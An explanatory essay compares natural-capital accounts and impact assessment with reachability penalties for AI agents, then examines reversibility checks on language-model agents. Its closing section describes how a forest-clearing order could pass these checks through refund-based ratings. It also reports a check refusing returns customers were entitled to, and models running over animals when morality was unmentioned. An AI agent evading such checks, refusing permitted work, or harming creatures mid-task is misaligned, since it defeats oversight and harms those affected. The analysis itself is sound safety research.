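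## What does natural-capital accounting measure that these penalties do not?

Many governments already keep broader records of their ecosystems than the hypothetical shared ledger of cleared parcels would. Natural-capital accounting treats ecosystems and other natural resources as assets that yield benefits over time, much as a company's accounts treat its machines. The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2024), known as SEEA EA, sets out the international rules for ecosystem accounts. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the rules in March 2021, when more than 34 countries were already compiling such accounts experimentally. European Union law makes some of these accounts compulsory from 2026, according to the CSO, Ireland's statistics office.

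An ecosystem account describes an ecosystem's condition and what people get from it. A reachability penalty depends on what an agent could still bring about. If a felled forest could regrow but never does, the accounts show a loss every year, while the undiscounted penalty is zero.

### From a map to a sum of money

Natural-capital accounts start from a map on which each patch of a single ecosystem type, such as one wetland, is a separate asset. The United Nations sets out five accounts to build on that map. The first records each asset's extent, usually measured as area. The second records its condition, which is its quality judged by living and non-living characteristics. The third and fourth record ecosystem services, which are what ecosystems contribute to the benefits people use or enjoy, first in physical units and then in money. The fifth records each asset's monetary value, which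 depends on the services people expect from it in future.

The table shows all five for the United Kingdom. The figures come from *UK natural capital accounts* (2025) by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), except for the bird figure, which comes from separate ONS work on habitats.

| Account | UK example |
|---|---|
| Extent | Woodland grew from 2.5 to 3.3 million hectares between 1990 and 2024 |
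| Condition | The woodland bird indicator was 32% lower in 2024 than in 1970 |
| Services in physical units | Forestry removed a net 18 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023 |
| Services in money | 16 services were worth £41 billion in 2023 |
| Asset value | £1.6 trillion in 2023 |

Woodland has expanded while woodland birds have declined, although the two trends were measured over different periods. Area is a weak guide to wildlife partly because the ONS definition of woodland includes managed plantations. If a landowner replaced an ancient wood with conifers, the recorded area would stay the same, and only the condition account could show the change.

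To value most services, ONS multiplies a quantity by a price. Where no market exists, it estimates what an ecosystem could charge in an imaginary one. The asset value then adds up the expected services of future years:

V = Σ_t (value of services in year t) · (discount factor for year t)

ONS assumes that renewable assets last 100 years. It generally discounts future services at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, 3.0% until year 75 and 2.5% after that. At these rates, a service that stays at £1 a year is worth about £29 as an asset. ONS discounts health benefits less, which raises their asset value. The health benefits of regular visits to nature were worth £7.9 billion in 2023. Their asset value was £508 billion, which is 64 times as much and nearly a third of the UK total. Most of the people who benefited visited urban green space or other urban habitats most often, so a penalty tied to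 asset value would protect a city park far more strongly than a remote bog.

ONS describes its totals as partial or minimum valuations. They leave out nature's intrinsic value and some services, including flood protection. ONS also found an error in the data on recreation and tourism spending. It expects the error to have only a minor effect on that service and planned to replace the figures in its 2026 edition.

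SEEA EA sets an international statistical standard for accounts of ecosystem extent, condition and physical services, but it offers only principles and recommendations for monetary valuation. The EU's reporting rules leave out the monetary accounts.

### Damage that could be undone

Peatland is a good test because people can often rewet it. An agent that drains a bog incurs no undiscounted penalty if it can block the drains again and the bog would eventually recover. In the UK accounts, damaged peat lowers the total every year. Peatlands emitted a net 15 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023, mainly because of degradation. Emissions from peatlands and other sources exceeded the amount that forests and other habitats removed, so the ONS valued greenhouse gas removal across all habitats at minus £330 million.

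A hypothetical forest shows how recovery affects asset value. The forest provides services worth 100 a year, which gives it an asset value of about 2,886 at the standard discount rates. Logging halves those services. If they return in full after 30 years, the asset value just after logging is about 1,966, a drop of 32%. If repeated logging keeps the services at half their original level, the asset value drops by half. The reachability penalty for the first round of logging is the same in both cases because the forest could recover equally fast.

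This advantage depends on a good forecast. Where ONS has no information about future services, it assumes they will stay at their average value over the past five years. One year after the logging, that average would be 90, so the asset value would fall by only 10%. After five years, the asset value would be down by the full 50%, even if the forest was about to recover. The same rule would miss an extinction debt or a lake close to its tipping point, because the services would still look normal.

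The annual value of an ecosystem's services can rise while the ecosystem is being damaged. Timber is one of these services, and the ONS values it by multiplying the amount of wood removed by the price of standing trees. A forest's annual value could therefore be highest in the year loggers clear it. A penalty on any fall in annual value would give an agent no reason to leave the trees standing that year.

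For timber and fish, ONS partly corrects for this by looking ahead. It uses forecasts of timber availability, and it values fish stocks over 100 years if fishing is sustainable but over 25 years if it is unsustainable or its status is unknown. At the standard rates, a stock loses 43% of its asset value when fishing becomes unsustainable, even if the catch has not yet fallen. The Forestry Commission (2026) puts the natural-capital value of England's woodland at £314.0 billion for 2023, and considered 57% of that woodland sustainably managed in March 2026. The total would be too high if woods outside that 57% could not keep providing the same services.

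Statisticians have long wanted to subtract such losses from national income. *Issues and options in accounting for ecosystem degradation and enhancement* (Obst, van de Ven et al., 2019) describes degradation as the cost of using up natural capital and states the aim of adjusting net domestic product for it. The adjusted figure would have the same form as r − β·d, with a charge for damage subtracted from output, but each kind of damage would have its own price, whereas a single β applies to every lost state.

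### A species with no known use

Because the accounts rely on those prices, they can miss the loss of a species that nobody uses, such as the beetle in the earlier example of the plot. Killing off the beetle made half of all states unreachable, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. In the UK accounts, its extinction would probably not change the asset value, because none of the 16 services would measurably decline. The same could be true of an insect that pollinates crops, as long as other species pollinate them too.

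The standard can still include such a species. Obst (2022), in a course on SEEA, lists species among the subjects that can have their own accounts, and SEEA EA has a category for the appreciation of ecosystems and species, which covers the value people place on a species without using it. But people can't count or appreciate a beetle they have never noticed. A reachability penalty also requires someone to put the beetle in the state description, but after that nobody has to find a use for it or ask what people would pay to keep it.

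Prices are also a weak measure because they can change while an ecosystem stays much the same. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National Ecosystem Accounts, experimental estimates* (2026) put the carbon stored in the country's grasslands, native forests, savannas and mangroves at A$59.5 billion in 2021–22. That was 37.6% more than the year before, although the amount of carbon had risen by only 0.2%. Higher carbon prices and general inflation explain the difference. An agent penalized for reducing this monetary value could have released about 27% of the carbon that year and left the value where it started.

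The value of water, by contrast, more than halved between 2015–16 and 2022–23, from A$1.85 billion to A$864 million, because wetter weather made it less scarce. A penalty on falling value would treat the end of a drought as damage. A designer could avoid both problems by holding prices fixed, but would then have to choose which year's prices to use.

The choice of valuation method may matter even more. *Valuing nature's contribution* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, July 2026) valued the climate regulation that the same kinds of ecosystem provided in 2021–22 at A$218 billion, using a technique that treats stored carbon as something ecosystems rent out. The two totals may not cover exactly the same service, but they differ by close to a factor of four. The bureau calls such valuation experimental and contestable.

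### A wetland and a treatment plant

Suppose the plantation agent drains a wetland that cleans a town's water, and the town builds a treatment plant that cleans the water equally well. The extent account would show less wetland and more built-up land, and the wetland's water-cleaning service would drop to zero. But the country's total wealth might not fall, because the treatment plant counts as wealth too.

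Environmental economists have long disagreed about whether a treatment plant can make up for the wetland it replaced. Onder and Van Rompaey (2024) count produced capital (such as factories), natural capital, the labour force and net foreign assets as parts of a nation's wealth. They test whether future generations will have as much as people today by checking whether real wealth per person declines. The plant can pass this test if it is worth at least as much as the wetland.

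The view economists call weak sustainability allows people to run down natural capital as long as they build up enough of something else. In the 1970s, John Hartwick worked out the conditions under which a country could use up a mineral deposit without lowering its consumption, by investing the profits in produced capital. Supporters of strong sustainability, such as Herman Daly, reply that natural and produced capital usually work together, so one can't simply replace the other. For example, a larger fishing fleet is no use in a sea without fish. Many of them accept some replacement but want to protect critical natural capital, which performs essential functions that nothing else can.

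A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. In it, well-being is some average of natural capital, N, and produced capital, K, which both start at 1. The table gives the K needed to keep well-being at 1 as N falls, for three ways of averaging.

| N that remains | Ordinary average, (N + K)/2 | Geometric average, √(N·K) | Harmonic average, 2NK/(N + K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
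| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Impossible |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 4 | Impossible |

With the ordinary average, produced capital can maintain well-being even after all natural capital is lost. With the geometric average, it can make up for any loss short of that, but each additional unit lost takes more produced capital to replace. Both averages fit weak sustainability. With the harmonic average, no amount of produced capital is enough once half of the natural capital is gone, so the half that has to remain is critical in this model.

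Partha Dasgupta gave a reason to expect something like the last column. In *The Economics of Biodiversity*, his 2021 review for the UK Treasury, he argued that many of nature's regulating and maintenance services, such as pollination, decomposition, nutrient cycling and climate regulation, complement one another. If people disrupt one badly enough, others may fail too. A treatment plant replaces one of the wetland's services, but it does not store carbon, slow floods or shelter the insects that pollinate nearby crops.

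His argument also exposes a problem with adding up separately priced services. A price measures what slightly more or less of a service is worth when everything else stays the same. Prices are therefore a poor guide to the value of a change large enough to damage several services at once, such as the loss of the plants in a clear shallow lake.

Defenders of weak sustainability can point out that towns treat water without wetlands, and that prices should rise as an ecosystem becomes scarce. Both points are fair for a small wetland in a region that has many. They are less convincing for the last few wetlands, particularly if nobody has priced the flood protection they provide. But strong sustainability has a practical difficulty too, because nobody can look up the critical level for a real ecosystem. Researchers still disagree about how common sharp thresholds are, let alone where they lie.

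A reachability penalty combines elements of strong and weak sustainability. Relative reachability counts gains as zero, so gaining access to states with a treatment plant never makes up for losing access to states with a wetland. In that respect it is even stricter than strong sustainability, since it treats a boulder and a wetland as equally irreplaceable. But the penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward (r − β·d), so enough reward can outweigh any of these losses. An agent that gets enough reward from producing palm oil can drain the last wetland, which a rule protecting critical natural capital would forbid.

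### What the freedom to wait is worth

Economists can put a price on an irreversible loss even when nobody knows whether the lost thing will prove valuable. Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed how to calculate it. Even for people who don't mind risk, an irreversible choice has an extra cost if they can expect to learn more later, because it prevents them from acting on what they learn.

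Suppose a hypothetical wetland can be developed or preserved over two periods, without discounting. Developing it yields 3 per period and is irreversible. Preserving it yields nothing in the first period and either 10 or 0 in the second, with equal odds. Anyone who preserves it in the first period learns which before deciding again.

| Decision | If the wetland is worth 10 | If it is worth 0 | Average |
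|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Preserve for good | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |

Waiting, the third row, has the highest value at 6.5, because the planner can keep the wetland if it proves valuable and develop it if it doesn't. A planner who compares only the first two rows will develop now, because 6 is more than 5. The freedom to decide later is worth 1.5, the difference between 6.5 and 5. Subtracting that from the value of developing now leaves 4.5, which is less than 5, so the planner correctly decides not to develop now.

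Waiting is valuable because the planner can learn more before deciding. Without new information by the second period, the best plan after waiting would be to preserve the wetland, which yields 5 on average, and developing now would be better. If p is the chance that the wetland is worth 10, waiting yields 3 + 7p on average, which beats developing now when p is above about 43%. A planner who ignores learning would preserve the wetland only if p was above 60%. When p is between 43% and 60%, that planner develops the wetland now, although waiting would yield more on average.

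Natural-capital accounts usually leave this value out. The ONS assumes by default that services stay constant, so this wetland, which provides none at present, would have an asset value of zero.

A reachability penalty does penalize the loss of an option, but the penalty does not change with what people learn. Suppose an agent's reward counts only the 3 points per period from development, and it incurs a penalty P for destroying the wetland. It ends up with 6 − P if it develops now, 3 − P if it develops later and 0 if it never does. If P is below 6, the agent develops at once. If P is above 6, it never develops, even after everyone learns that the wetland is worthless. No fixed penalty makes the agent take the best course, which is to wait and then decide.

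The penalty that would work is 5 in the first period, which is the wetland's average future value, and either 10 or 0 in the second, depending on what people had found out. The agent would then get 1 point from developing now and an average of 1.5 from waiting, so it would wait. Someone would have to estimate the wetland's value and update the penalty as the evidence came in.

Equal weights cause a further error, as they did with the boulder on the beetle's plot. If the model records the wetland only as intact or developed, d is 0.5 and P exceeds 6 only if β exceeds 12. A β that high would also stop an agent from splitting the boulder for any gain below 6 points, even though nobody expects the boulder to turn out to be valuable.

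Option value gives people a reason to keep a species with no known use, since someone may find a use for it later. But that use may have to be very valuable to justify waiting. If the example involved a beetle instead of the wetland, and the beetle had a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving useful, waiting would be better than developing only if the use was worth more than about 3,000. Nobody has reliable odds for a beetle that biologists have barely studied. Anyone who would save the beetle even if its use were worth less than that needs a reason other than its possible usefulness.

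## How does environmental impact assessment treat irreversible and cumulative harm?

Waiting before developing a wetland helps only if someone uses the time to find out what the wetland is worth. Environmental impact assessment gives governments a routine for doing this. Before a public authority approves a project, someone has to predict its effects, and the authority has to consider them. The practice began in the United States with the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA). *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) reports that at least 180 countries now require some form of it.

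These assessments cover irreversible harm, but only as one consideration among many, and officials weigh it afresh for each project.

### From screening to monitoring

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), amended in 2014, sets out a typical procedure. Suppose the oil palm plantation were in an EU country and its owner wanted to drain the peat swamp next door.

In screening, the authority decides whether a project needs an assessment. Some projects always do, such as peat extraction on more than 150 hectares. Land drainage for farming is on a second list of projects, for which each country sets thresholds or decides case by case. A case-by-case decision should normally take no more than 90 days, and the authority has to publish its reasons.

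Scoping determines what the assessment will cover. The owner can ask the authority for an opinion, for instance on whether to survey the swamp's fish.

The owner then has experts write a report that describes the environment as it is and as it would probably develop without the project, and predicts what the project would change. The scenario without the project is close to the inaction baseline, so if a pond on the site was silting up anyway, its loss would not count against the drainage. The report also has to state the main uncertainties. The public gets at least 30 days to comment on it.

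Next, the authority judges which effects are significant. It considers mitigation, which means avoiding, preventing or reducing significant harm, or offsetting it if possible. It can then refuse the project or approve it with conditions. If it approves the project, it must make sure the owner carries out the promised measures, and it decides how to monitor significant harm.

The report must also describe the alternatives the owner studied and explain the choice between them. Under the formula r − β·d, a plantation agent can reject a slightly less profitable method that would spare the swamp without explaining why. An owner who had studied that method would have to explain publicly why they rejected it, though the directive doesn't cover alternatives they never studied.

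### One criterion among several

An annex to the EU directive lists what authorities should consider about a project's likely impact when they screen it:

- its magnitude and spatial extent
- its nature
- whether it crosses borders
- its intensity and complexity
- its probability
- its expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility
- how it adds to the impact of other existing or approved projects
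- whether people could effectively reduce it

One of these eight criteria covers reversibility and three other properties. The annex gives no weights or formula, so a large but reversible impact can trigger an assessment, and a small irreversible one may not. Several of the other criteria cover harms that a reachability penalty misses, as some earlier examples show.

| Example | Undiscounted penalty | Criterion that would bear on it |
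|---|---|---|
| A dry season kills thousands of young fish, and the population recovers | 0 | Magnitude |
| The agent fells a forest that could regrow and farms the land forever | 0 | Duration |
| Fertiliser from the agent and its neighbours turns a lake turbid, and the agent could still clear it | 0 | Addition to other projects' impact |
| The agent splits a boulder | 0.5 | Magnitude, which is tiny |

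In the US, NEPA requires a full report, called an environmental impact statement, for projects with significant effects. The statement must cover five topics, including "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". Before Congress amended the law in 2023, this requirement covered all resources, so the new wording may exclude, for example, a beetle that lives only on private land.

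For decades, agencies judged the significance of environmental impacts by ten factors in regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. The council's *Terminology and Index* (1978) lists these factors, and reversibility is not among them. The closest are the loss of important scientific, cultural or historical resources and harm to endangered species or their critical habitat. Others include public controversy, unknown risks and the chance of setting a precedent. The document also defines many terms, but not "irreversible" or "irretrievable".

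Under the U.S. National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency may approve a project even after reporting that it will cause an irreversible loss. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme Court described NEPA as purely procedural, meaning that it requires agencies to report environmental effects but not to give them any particular weight. The Court contrasted it with later laws that impose restrictions, such as the Endangered Species Act. An equivalent rule for an AI agent would require it to log every irreversible change but would not reduce its reward for making one.

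### How the United States dropped its definition of cumulative impact

The 1978 regulations defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. Such impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency could not avoid a finding of significance by breaking an action into small parts. A later federal handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, connects the definition to Odum's tyranny of small decisions. It notes that more than 400 agencies may make decisions affecting a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

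In the example of the hundred forest parcels, this definition would have required each assessment to include the parcels already cleared and those that others were likely to clear. It would also have limited the tolerance, because agencies could exempt categories of minor actions only if the actions had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". The tolerance that let agents clear 84 of the parcels would have failed that test.

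The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) records the definition's repeal, along with a new rule that agencies should generally ignore effects that are remote in time. That rule could have excluded most extinction debts. The Council on Environmental Quality restored parts of the 1978 regulations in 2022. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the regulations, and the council concluded that it could no longer bind other agencies. It removed all its NEPA regulations in April 2025 and made the removal final in January 2026, as *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains.

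The statute is still in force and still requires impact statements to state irreversible commitments, but its list of required contents does not mention cumulative effects. Each agency now follows its own procedures, which can be loose. For example, the Department of Energy's procedures, quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025), let the department depart from them case by case.

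The Seven County ruling of May 29, 2025 narrowed the requirement further. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The board that approves railways had published an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The statement covered damage to local wetlands but did not fully analyse the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might cause, so a lower court cancelled the approval.

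The Supreme Court reversed this decision. It held that the board did not have to assess separate projects, even if the railway would foreseeably lead to them, and that courts should accept an agency's reasonable choices about how far an assessment extends. All eight participating justices agreed on the outcome, though three did not join the main opinion. The railway's own effects can still count even if they appear later or elsewhere. Non-binding White House guidance from September 2025 likewise tells agencies to consider only the action at hand, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

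On this point, a reachability penalty could be stricter than US law. Suppose the plantation agent builds a road into the swamp and loggers use it to clear the forest. A US agency could treat the logging as a separate project. A penalty that uses an inaction rollout would count the lost forest against the agent if the model predicted that the loggers would come and that the forest would be hard to restore.

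EU law requires developers to consider how their project's effects combine with those of existing or approved projects. They don't have to include clearings that others are likely to make but that haven't been approved.

In Australia, most clearing of threatened species' habitat escaped federal assessment because nobody referred it. Nelson (2019), in *Breaking Backs and Boiling Frogs*, found that under the law of the time, individually minor effects could also fall below the legal threshold of significance, and that each loss that escaped scrutiny became part of the baseline for judging the next. The 2025 reform's effect on small clearings will depend partly on whether the new regulator finds out about those that nobody refers.

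### How well assessments work

Legal duties to consider cumulative effects are common. Nelson and Shirley searched the laws of 195 countries and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 of them. But they warn that these laws will probably achieve little unless governments implement them better.

Blakley and Russell (2019), in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, reviewed 171 academic papers published between 2008 and 2018. They concluded that people still did not understand the concept well, and cited many reports that the practice had been rather ineffective. Developers often treat the assessment of cumulative effects as one more hurdle to approval. The Saskatchewan gas field that Noble described, where only a handful of wells received full assessments, is an extreme case.

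The academic literature may make practice look worse than it is. Blakley and Russell note that much of the best practical work appears in government and technical reports, which they did not review. They also see more innovation in regional assessments, which suit cumulative effects better than single-project assessments do.

Predictions are hard to check because someone has to return to the site and measure what happened. Nelson and Shirley report that critics doubt assessors can ever collect enough information to predict effects perfectly, and complain that the process puts too little emphasis on monitoring afterwards. An impact statement can therefore be thorough, satisfy a court and still be wrong about the swamp without anyone noticing. A penalty can also be wrong without anyone noticing if nobody compares the regrowth time in the agent's model with regrowth on real plots.

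An assessment can also be useful without changing the decision on the project. Nelson and Shirley give the example of a large Australian coal mine planned in the habitat of an endangered finch. The mine's assessment drew attention to how poorly other laws had controlled the land clearing that caused the bird's decline. A penalty applied during an agent's training would give the public no such information unless the operator published it.

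### Assessments and penalties compared

| | Impact assessment | Reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the baseline? | The developer drafts it, and officials and the public can dispute it | The designer chooses the type, and the agent's model supplies the forecast |
| What counts? | Many kinds of effect, with no common unit | Lost states, combined into one number |
| Can benefits outweigh harm? | Yes, if officials decide that they do | Yes, at a rate fixed by β |
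| Who can object? | Other public bodies, affected people and environmental groups | Nobody, unless the designer provides a way |
| How long does it take? | Months or years | It can apply at every step |

As with biodiversity offsets, developers have a reason to exaggerate how badly a site would fare without their project. The main safeguard is that other people see the forecast before the decision. EU law also requires an authority to separate conflicting roles when it decides on a project that it is also developing. An agent that forecasts its own baseline has conflicting roles too, because a bleak forecast lowers its penalty.

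US law handles one baseline problem better than the penalties do, because an agency that considers taking no action has to analyse any environmental harm that would result. For the unmown fen, where the inaction baseline gave no penalty, a proper assessment would have to report the spread of shrubs as a harm that results from not mowing.

Neither system guarantees protection for the last wetland. The railway board decided that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the damage, just as producing enough palm oil can outweigh a penalty. Officials can at least treat a beetle and a boulder differently, which changing β cannot do, but their judgements are less predictable. Nelson and Shirley describe decisions about significance as especially subjective. They also describe the choice of baseline as a value judgement, since officials can compare a site with its condition today or before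 colonisation.

### What a designer could borrow

Screening is the easiest part to copy. The designer could let routine actions through and send others to a person, depending on their size and location. The EU criteria single out wetlands, coasts, forests and places where nature recovers slowly. If any action that lowers the water level in peat triggered a review, a person would check the drainage of the swamp even if the agent's model classified it as reversible. The trigger should depend on running totals as well as single actions, because the agent could otherwise drain the swamp in steps too small to trigger a review.

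The reviewer could then consider several criteria separately instead of relying on d alone. A report that a clearing is reversible, will last 30 years and affects a tenth of a species' habitat is more useful than a penalty of 0.

Whatever the value of β, reachability gives the agent credit for being able to restore a forest, whether or not it ever does. Follow-up checks would address this weakness. A designer could deduct 15 points for clearing the forest, the same penalty as for exterminating the beetle when β is 30, and return the points as surveys found the forest recovering. An agent that raised seedlings but never planted them would get nothing back. Someone other than the agent would have to do the surveys, and an agent whose job ended after ten years would have little reason to start a recovery that takes 120 years.

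The slow parts of the procedure are impractical for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and screening sent one in a thousand to a 30-day public consultation, 30 consultations would be open at any time. At one in a hundred, there would be 300. US agencies have up to two years to complete an impact statement, so starting one a day would mean up to 730 in preparation at once. Few people would read them, and the agent would have to wait for permission even when its crops needed water.

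The 1978 US regulations partly addressed this through tiering, in which an agency assessed a broad programme first and later assessments covered only what was specific to each project. Similarly, people could assess a plantation agent's plan for the whole season, including limits on water levels, fertiliser and total clearing. The agent could act freely within those limits but would need a new review to exceed them.

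Such an approval would also need an expiry date. EU authorities must check that their conclusions about a project are still up to date before they grant consent, and member states can limit how long those conclusions remain valid. On the plantation, a plan based on last year's map of the swamp could let the agent clear a patch that has since become the last habitat of the swamp's frogs.

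## Do the reversibility checks used on language-model agents notice ecological harm?

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which means sending requests to outside software that can edit a file, book a flight or pay a bill. A fast reversibility check already exists for these agents. Before a call goes out, the check rates whether anyone could undo its effects. Calls that are easy to undo go ahead, and the others need a person's approval or are blocked.

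A reversibility check needs only some recorded facts about each tool, so it is far easier than relative reachability to use outside a gridworld. But what it catches depends on what people knew about the tool when they recorded them.

### How the checks work

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five levels, which they call Reversibility Classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
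|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A known further step makes up for the call at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can take back the effect or make up for it | Never act without permission |

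With help from AI, they rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to software. They put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. An unrated tool normally counts as R4. By default, the software prompts for approval at R2 and above.

Many tools also come with hints from their makers, such as a read-only label. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their own classes for 118 of them. The hint-based class was more cautious for 85 tools and less cautious for 33. Neither set of ratings is clearly right. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their own ratings with an AI's help, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a higher class. Part of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

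*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. Someone first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, for instance by another tool that cancels them exactly or makes up for them at some loss. Starting from the latest call, POLAR then looks for a sequence of calls that would undo what the agent is about to do. Each step in the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence as a whole gets the lowest of these scores. POLAR blocks the agent's call if that score is below 0.80 or if no sequence exists.

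Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The four weakest models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1 on the airline tasks. Scores fell for five of the six models on the shop tasks, probably because POLAR refused returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request. In a test with one model, a version that refused almost every change did about as well as the full one on the airline tasks, so the gains may come from refusing more often rather than from the search. The task scores don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

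In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use reversibility for another purpose, to help agents cope when users change their minds halfway through a task. They call an action idempotent if it changes nothing in the world, reversible if the agent can undo it exactly, compensable if a further action can make up for it, and irreversible if nothing can undo it or make up for it. Reading a file is idempotent, and booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee is compensable.

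They measure the loss from a change of plan as the compensation required plus the work thrown away. They show that if a compensable action conflicts with the new instructions, even a perfect planner has to compensate for it, and if an irreversible action conflicts with them, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the user. Their method goes back only as far as the earliest conflict. In tests with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting again and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

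### An order to clear 20 hectares

Suppose the plantation agent can use a booking tool to hire a clearing contractor with unusually generous terms, which let customers cancel within 14 days for a 90% refund. The agent orders the clearing of 20 hectares of swamp forest. A crew starts on day 3 and finishes on day 6. On day 10 the plantation's owner changes their mind, so the agent cancels the order and gets the refund. The booking system now shows a cancelled order and a refund, but all the trees are gone.

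The rating of this order depends on whether it reflects the booking terms or the felling.

| Check | Rating from the booking terms | Rating from the felling |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility Classes | R2 | R3 or R4 |
| POLAR | 0.855, so the order goes ahead | 0, so POLAR refuses the order |
| Classes of Zhai and colleagues | Compensable | Irreversible |

Classifying the call as R2 would be a mistake under Waghmare and Sufi's own definitions. They classify a call by its consequences as well as by the record it leaves, and the worst effect determines the class. R3 explicitly includes physical changes. They also warn that a refund does not show that all the consequences are limited.

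The ratings were based on evidence about each tool, and the software cannot discover effects that nobody recorded. Evidence about a booking tool would mostly concern orders and payments. But the tool might be used to book someone to mow a lawn, so its name and functions reveal little about the physical effects of a booking.

Even the mistaken R2 rating gives the forest some protection, because the default settings would send the order to a person. That protection disappears if the operator has approved a budget for R2 calls, since a spending limit does not restrict how much forest the agent can clear. People may also approve orders without looking closely. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, and their check would have sent 1,904 calls, about one in five, to a person for approval. Someone answering that many requests is unlikely to look up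 each plot on a habitat map.

POLAR would probably let the order through. The score of 0.855 in the table assumes that the person describing the tool is 95% confident in the entry and treats the fee as a 10% loss (0.95 × 0.90). The instructions for writing these entries make it likely that the trees will be overlooked. They are a series of questions, and the first one that fits decides the entry. The question about whether a further call could reverse the action at some cost, such as a fee, comes before the question about whether the action uses something up permanently. An order with a cancellation fee fits the earlier question, so the person never reaches the later one, which would cover the trees. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that POLAR can wrongly approve a call if its list omits an irreversible effect.

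Zhai and colleagues count every change the agent makes to its surroundings as part of the state of the world, so the felled trees are included. But they base their cost calculation only on the user's wishes. An action is compensable if the agent can bring the world to a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. If the owner cancelled only to save money, the refund achieves this. The cost then includes the fee and the wasted work but not the loss of the forest.

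They recommend redesigning tools so that agents can undo more of their actions. If the contractor dropped the cancellation fee, the order might count as fully reversible, even though the crew would fell the same trees. Their suggestion to delay irreversible steps would help more. If the contractor waited 30 days before sending a crew, cancelling during the wait would save both the forest and the money, and someone could survey the plot before any felling.

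Waghmare and Sufi's software also lets the operator make the rating depend on the details of the order. Every clearing order could start at R4, with a lower class only for plots where a surveyor has found nothing but old palms due for replanting. The software can take earlier calls into account too. For example, once an agent has read data, a later call that could send data outside moves up to R4. A similar rule could require approval once an agent's orders add up to five hectares, although it wouldn't cover clearing by many agents acting separately.

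Undoing an action can itself cause harm. For example, draining a reservoir to reverse its filling can harm waterbirds that have come to breed there. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file to its original contents erased any edits a colleague had made since.

Research on agent safety often uses ecological words for software. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a category called "environment and ecosystem risks", but the ecosystem consists of tools and online services. The category includes physical harm to people and property, financial liability and malicious software. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does include effects on natural ecosystems, under one of the 20 headings in its tests of language models. However, those tests assess the models and would not correct a wrong rating for a booking tool.

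### What agents do when nobody mentions the harm

If the check lets the clearing order through, the forest survives only if the agent decides not to place the order. *HarvestBench* gives some evidence on how agents behave when their task doesn't mention a harm. Nine language models each ran two tractors in a simulated corn harvest and made 7,201 decisions. When an obstacle blocked the route, the model could drive over it, swerve or leave the pasture. Driving over an animal used no fuel, and swerving usually used 2 units. Hitting a rock used 10 units and damaged the tractor. All nine models avoided almost every rock, so they understood the choice.

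In the main test, the instructions listed morality as one of three things that would count towards the score, but didn't define morality or mention animals. The share of encounters in which a model drove over the animal ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then removed the references to morality. The table shows the results for the six models that reasoned before answering in both versions.

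| Model | Kill rate with morality mentioned | Kill rate without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

These models could clearly avoid the animals while giving up little, but they rarely did so unless the instructions mentioned morality. An instruction to raise a plantation's yield resembles the version that didn't mention morality. The setting may exaggerate the effect, because the prompt said driving over an animal carried no penalty, and some models wrote that they were playing a game. However, both versions included an instruction to act as though the consequences were real.

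Mentioning morality did not reliably fix the problem either. The original instructions included four lines on operating the tractor. Removing them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from 38.7% to about 4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 17.8% to about 3%. A real plantation agent would have far more than four lines of operating instructions.

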